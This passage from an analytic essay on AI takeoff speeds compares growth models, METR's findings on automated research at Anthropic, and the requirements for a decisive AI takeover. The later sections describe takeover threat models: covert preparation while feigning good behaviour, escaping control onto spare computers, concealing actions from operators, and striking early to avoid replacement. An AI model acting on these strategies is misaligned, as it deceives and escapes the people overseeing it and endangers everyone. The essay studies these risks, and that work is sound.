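The difference between the scenarios depends on Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly new ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. They estimate Φ at 0.95 from the history of American business as a whole and 2.06 from the computer industry. Even at 2.06, the growth explosion takes about 40 years because people still slow down the last tasks.

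Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how soon automation will happen, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Timing seems to me the right thing to question, because even the faster scenario assumes that machines improve at the pace of the computer industry since the 1980s. If AI could do nearly any cognitive task within a few years, we couldn't tell from Jones and Tonetti's historical data how the economy would respond.

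Growth is much faster in *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, spending on computing power improves AI, AI automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. This happens over about a decade, even though the model includes weak links.

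The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that AI with enough computing power can do any task without robots. It also assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's long-run consumption, and in the standard version this planner knows how AI will turn out. On Epoch AI's default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. The world economy also grows by 23% in 2027 on these settings, as the hosts of Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an economics podcast, pointed out with some astonishment.

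A critic complained in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that the model leaves out regulation, law and social resistance, which are exactly what one would want to know about. Yudkowsky's whole case about diffusion is about these omitted factors. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called several of its cost assumptions controversial. Epoch AI answers in *AI and explosive growth redux* that people can always add bottlenecks until a model gives the modest result they expected. That is fair, but it is also a choice to assume that the model's planner faces no permits or lawsuits.

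Most other forecasts are far lower. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates by economists at the OECD and the European Central Bank that AI will add between about 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points to growth. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, which RAND treats as an upper bound. That would raise 3% growth to about 7%.

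The economists and Epoch AI are mostly answering different questions. The lowest estimates describe AI much like today's spreading at an ordinary pace, while *GATE* describes AI that can do everything and is allowed to. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Neither kind of model estimates how long governments and companies would take to let such AI work, so neither really measures d.

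### A building boom or a productivity boom?

Building data centres can also raise growth before anyone gains much from using AI. In *GATE*, investment in computing power exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model. Most of that spending in the model comes before AI produces much of value.

Spending on this scale counts as output, but it can't double output in four years by itself. If it rose from 0.2% to 10% of today's world output over four years and displaced nothing else, it would add about 2.4 percentage points to growth in each of those years. Once it stopped rising, it would add nothing to growth, even if companies kept building at the same rate. If the money came out of other investment, as it does at first in *GATE*, total output might hardly change. Imported chips don't count towards a country's output, so its growth figures can also understate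 how much its companies are spending.

The sign to look for is therefore rising output per hour across many industries, especially those that sell nothing to AI companies. A rise in total output alone could come from construction. Falling employment is also an unreliable sign, because companies cut jobs in recessions and because AI can raise demand for people who do the remaining tasks, as happened with radiologists.

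History gives little reason to expect an early jump in growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. An August 2026 post on Conversable Economist still called 2% a good description of the whole period and forecast that AI's effect on growth would look modest for a decade or two. But Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions.

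### The case for slow diffusion without a sudden act

Slow uptake alone is not evidence for Yudkowsky's order. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, developing products from them and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new systems slowly, for good reason. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that greater intelligence automatically gives an AI power over people. They expect that companies will have strong reasons to keep AI under control and that more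 and more human work will consist of supervising it.

In the earlier notation, they accept a long d but think that g is longer still, or that an AI able to act decisively never gets the chance. So d alone can't settle which takeoff comes first. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a forum post about the economist Eli Dourado's essay on AI's limited economic effects, made a similar point. The commenter said that evidence that AI will have little effect on the economy should make people expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences rather than a sudden one.

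This account of adoption is persuasive for AI that operates where people have deployed it. It applies less well to an AI that escapes, or to a person who uses AI to carry out an attack, because hospital approval rules, for example, would not slow down either of them.

Jones, who agrees with them about slow growth, sees this danger in his own theory. Making most of a chain's links infinitely strong achieves little, but breaking one can ruin the chain. AI's benefits may therefore come slowly while its harms come quickly, for instance if someone used an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could do terrible damage without being decisive, since breaking things is easier than taking control of them. Even so, weak links lengthen d but not g.

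### Kokotajlo's argument against measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that world output is a poor guide to when takeoff happens and how fast it is. He thinks people should care most about the point of no return, after which they can no longer change how the AI transition turns out. It could come when an AI acts, or years earlier, when people make a mistake they cannot undo.

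One set of AI abilities will speed up the economy after some delay. Another set will bring about the point of no return after a different delay. Kokotajlo says that anybody who expects the two events to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, and offers several ways this could happen:

- **Cost.** Replacing millions of workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are. One brilliant AI that costs $1 million a day to run could already be the power behind a political leader.
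- **Speed.** New products need designs, tests and factories. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- **Opposition.** An AI with the wrong goals might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Plenty of respected people would already be saying so.
- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.

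He then describes a world that meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff after people have lost control. A government takes over the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return passes. But it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, too late to give anyone a useful warning.

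Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for other peoples to change which cultures would dominate the world. World output was then still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

The example is weaker than it looks because the conquests took two centuries, and a world average could hide rapid gains in the few states that carried them out. Christiano also objected to it, and Kokotajlo said he took the objection seriously. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, one writer conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported part of the argument less than they had thought. Another suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, since investors might anticipate an AI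 boom before output rose.

The list of scenarios is also one-sided. Adding a scenario makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but it would be just as easy to write a long list of ways for growth to come first. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return. His argument shows that the two can happen at different times, but it gives only rough reasons for thinking that control will be lost first.

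Davidson, by contrast, thought AI would probably be adding at least $3 trillion a year to the economy by the time it could disempower humanity. He put the chance that it would be adding less at about 15%, though he called that estimate especially uncertain. Automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks would add $3 trillion, and he expected AI to be able to do at least 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. People will also be training AI to be useful and trying to stop it from becoming dangerous.

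This is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky than to Kokotajlo. An extra $3 trillion from AI would make the economy only about 3% larger, which is well short of a boom. People could also pass the point of no return before any AI was able to disempower them.

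## Automated AI research and the gap between laboratories and the public

AI research is the one kind of work that AI could transform without first spreading through the wider economy, because the same companies build the AI, use it and get the results. If AI speeds up research enough, g could shrink from years to months while most customers are still learning to use last year's product. Diffusion would then be too slow even if businesses adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity or computers.

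### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how AI companies already use their models to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. Better models do more of this work, which produces still better models. People limit the speed of this loop as long as they make the important decisions. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, sees the end point as AI that handles the entire cycle, from choosing a research question to training and testing the next system.

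*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, separates three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips or help to produce more chips. Better software needs no new factory, so faster AI progress from software alone could leave world output almost unchanged. The more AI progress depends on making chips, the more likely the economy is to speed up first.

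### How long does mediocre self-improvement last?

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's point that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but they disagreed about how long before. Yudkowsky thought the interval could be a month, or possibly an hour, and took Christiano to mean something like five years.

Yudkowsky bases his estimate of a month on human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. Those 10,000 years are about 0.17% of the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and the same share of the 70 years since AI research began is six weeks, roughly the month he estimates. But the comparison assumes that automated research will outpace human research by about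 as much as human culture outpaced genetic change, which Christiano disputes.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. Once a laboratory has a working general AI, it could make a version 100 times as large by adding 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Far more brainpower would then go into designing the next AI than people had put into designing the first. But a company that had already used most of its chips to build the system could not suddenly find 100 times as many.

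### Twenty-four months against three years

Christiano's own figures can lead to Yudkowsky's order, in which AI can act decisively before it transforms the economy. Christiano has research productivity double in 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, so all the doublings fit into 24 months. Suppose the first doubling starts when AI matches the human contribution to AI research, and that the same AI could also drive a boom, but businesses take three years to adopt it. Suppose too that an AI able to act decisively requires ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, and then half a year to prepare. It would act after about two and a half years, six months before growth accelerated.

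The example assumes that a doubling can eventually take hours. Real research has to wait for training runs and experiments, so here is the same example with a limit on how short a doubling can be:

| Shortest possible doubling | Ten doublings take | Decisive act | Compared with a boom starting in year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 24 months | year 2.5 | 6 months earlier |
| 1 month | 28.5 months | year 2.9 | 6 weeks earlier |
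| 3 months | 42 months | year 4 | 1 year later |
| 6 months | 66 months | year 6 | 3 years later |
| 12 months | 120 months | year 10.5 | 7.5 years later |

A limit of three months is enough to reverse the order. A four-year doubling of world output would finish first, in year 7, only if the limit were more than six months. Christiano's view therefore requires either fairly strong limits on research or a boom that is already under way when AI catches up with human researchers.

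The same doublings widen the gap between a laboratory's best AI and the products its customers can buy, even if the release delay stays constant, because more progress happens during each delay. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after it starts using it internally, and productivity follows a smooth curve, with successive doublings taking 12, 6 and 3 months. The internal model is 1.25 times as productive as the public one at month 12, twice as productive at month 21, and five times as productive about three weeks before month 24.

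The same arithmetic applies to a rival laboratory that is always three months behind. Christiano expects competitors to have systems nearly as good as the leader's, but near the end of this curve, a laboratory three months behind would have a much weaker system.

### How far software could go alone

Researchers call a self-sustaining software loop a software intelligence explosion. Whether the loop accelerates or dies away depends mostly on the returns to research, which Davidson and his co-authors write as r. This is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as good.

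Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Each doubling of software needs 2 to the power 1/r times as much research as the previous one, but the AI works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/r − 1) times as long. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1, in which case good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

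The table applies this formula to ten doublings, in one case starting with a doubling that takes 12 months, and in the other with research that becomes eight times as fast on the day AI takes it over:

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, first one 12 months | Ten doublings, eight times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 18,000 years | 2,200 years |
| 1 | just as long | 10 years | 15 months |
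| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | 9 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 years | 4 months |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, and an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, centred on 8. They estimated a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Unlike the table, their model includes diminishing returns from adding more AI researchers and an eventual limit to software progress.

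The estimated values of r range from one at which the process stops almost at once to one at which it finishes within months, so the estimate doesn't strongly support either man. It does show that Christiano's doublings were fast, because doublings that halve in length each time would require r to be infinite under this formula, meaning that improvements never become harder to find. More chips could make up some of the difference, but then progress would no longer come from software alone.

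The main objection to the idea of an explosion of this kind is that computing power is scarce. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In the past, laboratories added both researchers and chips for experiments each year. An estimate of r based on that growth may therefore credit researchers with gains that came partly from chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

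Eth and Davidson take seriously both the objection and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, but they see possible workarounds. They argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each round of the loop could shorten the next. This answers the objection for small-scale experiments, but it is less convincing for tests of the largest models, because laboratories tend to use any efficiency gains to make those models larger.

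### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a software-driven takeoff. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its AI mainly to do AI research. With an early system, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would with people alone. By January 2027 a successor has tripled the pace, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use. In September, hundreds of thousands of copies of a later system produce about a year of algorithmic progress every week, even though they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Meanwhile, the public has a smaller, cheaper version of an older model.

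In one of the two endings, people lose control of the AI within months. The AI then builds robots and factories with the government's approval, the economy booms, and the AI kills everyone in 2030. The boom comes before the killing but after the AI is able to take over, so it is not an economic takeoff in the strict sense. Kokotajlo gave the same order of events in his 2020 argument about the point of no return.

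The scenario depends on how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by about three years, mostly because it had come to expect AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo has since moved his own forecast closer to the original. In November 2026 he thought it slightly more likely than not that a company would fully automate AI research in 2027, though he said it might take until 2028 or 2029.

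### Erdil's doubts

Kokotajlo gave that forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, though Patel summarised his figure as about 20%.

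Erdil said the difference depended on whether better AI could keep getting more progress from fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. An explosion would require this to continue through many tenfold improvements, and he didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that it would. His median date for full automation is 2040. The opening chapter of Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was about why artificial general intelligence would take another three decades, so Erdil also seems to have moved closer to Kokotajlo.

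Full automation in 2040 would leave 14 years for weaker AI to spread, more than the roughly ten years Davidson expected widespread adoption to take. Erdil also has a reason to expect ordinary work to be automated first. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating jobs across the economy. They reasoned that research requires many of the same skills as other jobs, so an AI with all the skills needed for research could already do most other jobs.

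That argument holds if companies automate research one whole job at a time. But AI can greatly speed up research by doing only part of it, and a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's permission or a customer's trust to use an unreliable model on its own code. Erdil still expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and he gives the explosion a probability most people would find alarming.

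### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

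Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, AI was adding about 0.7 times Anthropic's earlier total rate of progress, which would already put the company most of the way to Christiano's crossover point.

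This does not show that software alone could drive an explosion. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, though no faster than before, and Erdil's doubts are about what would happen if that growth stopped.

The index also measures tasks that are easy to specify and check, which METR warned could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, more automation could make the figure an underestimate. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

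Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, but the larger and smaller figures could both be true. If AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged,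 the whole company would move about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast, so any large further gain would have to come from the work that AI could not yet do.

Much of that work involves judgment. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Staff told METR that progress came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but this only doubles the pace of progress, which suggests that writing code was not most of the work.

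Christiano has drawn a more worrying conclusion from recent progress. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued in a November lecture that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. This difference is serious because a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model.

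Christiano nevertheless told Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. The 2021 doublings allow for this, because all of them after the first fit into 12 months. He also said there was very little chance that the transition would look smooth, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). If superintelligence did arrive within a year, the economy would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first.

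### What the public could not see

METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training the three recent ones in July, in August or September, and in September or October. When METR published on 5 November, Anthropic had therefore had the oldest of the three for at least three months. Three months at the new pace produces about as much progress as six months at the old pace.

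The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress, which would have been a reasonable conclusion from the public models alone. He also judges that a doubled pace puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose, since the scenario counts only progress in algorithms and METR measured overall progress.

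METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration of the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared the report with a private version and other internal data.

Laboratories also use their models much more heavily than customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference in computing power at about 10,000 times. A company can't use the same chips for research and for serving customers at once, so a laboratory that expects quick results from research has a reason to slow its own product down. Self-improvement could then shorten g and lengthen d at the same time.

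People outside the laboratories can find automated AI research hard to believe. One reader told Patel that he used AI in his job every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that current models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expected superintelligence by 2030. They could both be right about what they had seen, since the reader was describing AI in an ordinary workplace and Patel's forecast was about AI research.

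### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces his announcement, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also begun to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to research future models, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

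In the earlier example, if each of the ten doublings needed a new model, there would be nine such waits between them. Waits of 14 days would move the decisive act from year 2.5 to about year 2.8, still just before the boom. Waits of 60 days would move it to year 4, and waits of 90 days to year 4.7. Two weeks is long enough to test a new model, but waits that short probably wouldn't delay the decisive act until after the boom.

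These figures assume that every leading company waits. Amodei said the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and in September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A rival that did not wait could overtake Anthropic, and the rival's progress would then determine g.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The pause keeps useful abilities from businesses as well as dangerous ones from the public. While it lasts, it lengthens d, whereas the 14-day wait lengthens g. The pause therefore makes the economy less likely to speed up first, even if it makes the world safer.

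## What a decisive physical act requires, and whether it could be prepared unseen

An AI that can plan a decisive act still needs equipment, materials and time to carry it out, and somebody may notice the preparations. If preparing takes years and a large industry, the economy will probably speed up first, even if businesses are slow to adopt AI. If it takes a few weeks and one laboratory, the preparation time p is close to zero and no warning will appear in economic statistics.

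### Disabling opponents, keeping power and building

"Decisive" covers acts with very different requirements. An AI might disable everyone who could stop it, and it might also have to keep power afterwards, which means keeping its computers running. Or it might build something enormous, like the Dyson sphere in Max H's list of examples.

| Aim | What the AI needs | Would world output show the preparation? |
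| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable opponents | Possibly one laboratory, or control of other people's computers | No |
| Keep power without human help | Electricity, repairs and eventually new chips | Only if the machines that provide them are very numerous |
| Build a Dyson sphere | An industry trillions of times larger than today's | Yes, if anybody is still keeping accounts |

The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use, so an industry would have to double about 44 times to capture all of it, which would take 44 years at one doubling a year. Nobody could do this in secret, but an AI that had already disabled its opponents would not need secrecy.

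It is harder to judge what an AI would need to keep control. If it killed the people who run power stations, it would soon lose its own electricity unless it had machines to run and repair a power supply from the first day. An AI that relies on human supply chains therefore has a reason to wait. After killing them, an AI would still have years to build a chip industry, because if 5% of its chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years. It could instead seize control of governments and companies and leave people at work, and would then need very little industry of its own.

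MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that a superintelligent AI would need people only briefly, partly because people will already have handed much of their infrastructure to AI or to systems that AI can hack, and partly because the AI could pay or manipulate people into helping it build its own. The first reason assumes that AI has spread widely through the economy before the act, which fits Christiano's order better than Yudkowsky's, but the second doesn't require AI to have spread at all.

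### How little might be enough

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI with an ordinary connection to the outside world could soon stop depending on human infrastructure. His main example, as in his 2013 paper, was molecular machinery. The machines would copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, and the people who helped make the first ones wouldn't know they were working for an AI.

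The starting base can be so small because it copies itself. One gram that doubled every day would become about 1,000 tonnes after 30 days. None of this growth would pass through a market, so it would not show up in measures of world output.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a similar sequence that doesn't depend on any particular technology. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares covertly, making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping from human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, research into new technology, and making money.

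Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. This condition becomes harder to meet once other people have powerful AI too. An AI that could outwit the whole world of 2014 might be unremarkable in the middle of an AI boom, so if the boom starts first, it could also delay the decisive act.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence always brings a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave people enormous power over other animals, but Davis answers that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligent AI might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger intelligence but no enormous power over it.

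### Winning by numbers

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI takeover doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines AIs only about as capable as human remote workers and asks how many there would be.

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on each computer.

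The total depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be about 3 million copies, which is still more than the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

Karnofsky assumes that AIs want to take over and that they cooperate with one another, then asks whether they would win. He agrees that people could make this harder by switching off servers once they noticed trouble. But he thinks a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe to operate, for example by recruiting human allies or by appearing to work normally for the company that owns the servers. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post that tries to turn his argument into a detailed story, objects that he leaves out the likely geopolitical context and the general messiness of events.

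If Karnofsky is right, the first AI able to drive a boom is also the first able to act decisively, at least once its owner runs enough copies. That makes g about zero, so only p and d matter. He describes two ways this might go:

- People put AI to work throughout the economy, including in robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and power grow, then join forces when they see a chance to win. People have done most of the preparation for them, and the economy has probably sped up first.
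- People deliberately restrict AI to a small share of the world's computers. An AI that escapes can then copy itself onto the rest, a situation that the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." There has been no boom, and the first sign of trouble might be some unfamiliar customers renting servers.

The second case is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to slow AI's spread, because unused computing power would shorten p. It also requires an AI that can make money without attracting attention, which might be hard. In a discussion under the reading group's summary, one reader imagined a trading AI that acquired a significant share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would permanently shut down electronic trading rather than let a single trader become so dominant.

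A smaller fortune would be much easier to overlook. If an AI spent $10 billion on preparation, that would be about 0.01% of world output. Banks or tax inspectors might notice the spending, but economists studying growth would not.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Yudkowsky's example has real research behind it. In a 1991 thesis, Eric Drexler proposed that tiny factories could assemble products molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build one from diamond-like materials, which are strong enough to make very small mechanical parts. A computational physicist who writes as titotal recounts this history in the 2023 forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*.

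Freitas and Merkle's group planned four stages, expecting to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, everything it published was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but the atoms usually came away with the tool. One version of the tool failed every time and another four times out of five. A later paper claimed that the second version worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found very unlikely.

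Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team spent ten months on diamond but got only a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. By the early 2010s the collaboration seems to have ended without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

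Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied to the critic Richard Jones that several of his objections were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". The Nottingham experiments began the same year, and the small team running them gave up after ten months because of those challenges. This is weak evidence about what millions of capable AI researchers could do in the same time. It is better evidence about the kind of work they would face, since preparing instruments and surfaces takes time in a laboratory however good the theory is.

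*Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-replicating machines that would outdo living things, points out that a machine made of scarce materials could not easily find enough of them to copy itself outside a controlled environment. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing because they run out of iron. A microscopic machine also can't keep one part much hotter than another, so methods like melting material to shape it won't work.

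Yudkowsky can answer that his scenario was only a lower bound, and that a real superintelligence would find something better. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the whole danger because of one flaw. (In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal denied dismissing the danger this way, and said the post examined only one proposed method.) But a lower bound has to be achievable, so if diamond machinery turned out to be impractical, the argument would need another example.

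MIRI's example is life itself. Algae can double in less than a day using sunlight, so physics allows tiny machines that copy themselves quickly. An AI that only matched biology might be able to spread disease or design organisms that replace some human work. This is a much safer claim than Yudkowsky's about diamond. But it makes a quick way to disable opponents more plausible than a quick way to keep control, because no known organism makes computer chips or repairs power lines.

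### Experiments and defences

Most of the uncertainty about p comes from experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but that progress will accelerate much less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computational biology.

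Suppose a decisive technology needs 40 rounds of laboratory work, each taking two weeks and depending on the last. That makes p about a year and a half. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person still has to wait two weeks for each result. But if it learns four times as much from every round, it needs only ten rounds, and p falls to less than five months. Intelligence shortens the work mainly by making some experiments unnecessary, and nobody knows how many it could remove.

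*AGI Ruin* argues that developers can't train an AI to stop all rival AI projects by letting it fail 1,000 times first, because people will notice. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI's good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to a dangerous task it has never tried. An AI acting on its own behalf would also lack practice, which makes its task look harder. It could test the parts of its plan in secret, but it could not rehearse the attack itself, and people would react to a failed attempt.

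Critics also say that earlier waves of technology would give people better detectors, medicine and computer security before any AI could build molecular machines. This seems likely if defenders adopt new AI promptly. If hospitals and governments take ten years to install it, the defences could exist in laboratories without protecting the public. The critics' argument is therefore strongest if d is short, which is also the case in which the economy speeds up first.

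### Why an AI might do nothing until it can win

An AI preparing in secret may behave well for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, even if its abilities grow smoothly. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing and takes no forbidden action because it doesn't want its operators to catch it. In his discussion with Christiano, he suggested that an AI able to hide everything might follow only two hours later, and that this AI would take forbidden actions.

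The gap between 95% and 100% matters because small risks add up over a long plan, as in the 100-step task earlier. If the operators have a 5% chance of understanding each of 50 suspicious steps, the AI goes unnoticed only about 8% of the time. If the chance is 0.1% per step, it goes unnoticed 95% of the time.

Whether an AI waits also depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. In a simple model made for this reference, an AI's chance of a successful takeover starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a month, and the AI will act once the chance reaches 90%. It behaves perfectly for eight months and acts in the ninth. But if it expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, waiting is worth almost nothing to it, and it might try at 10%, even though it would most likely fail.

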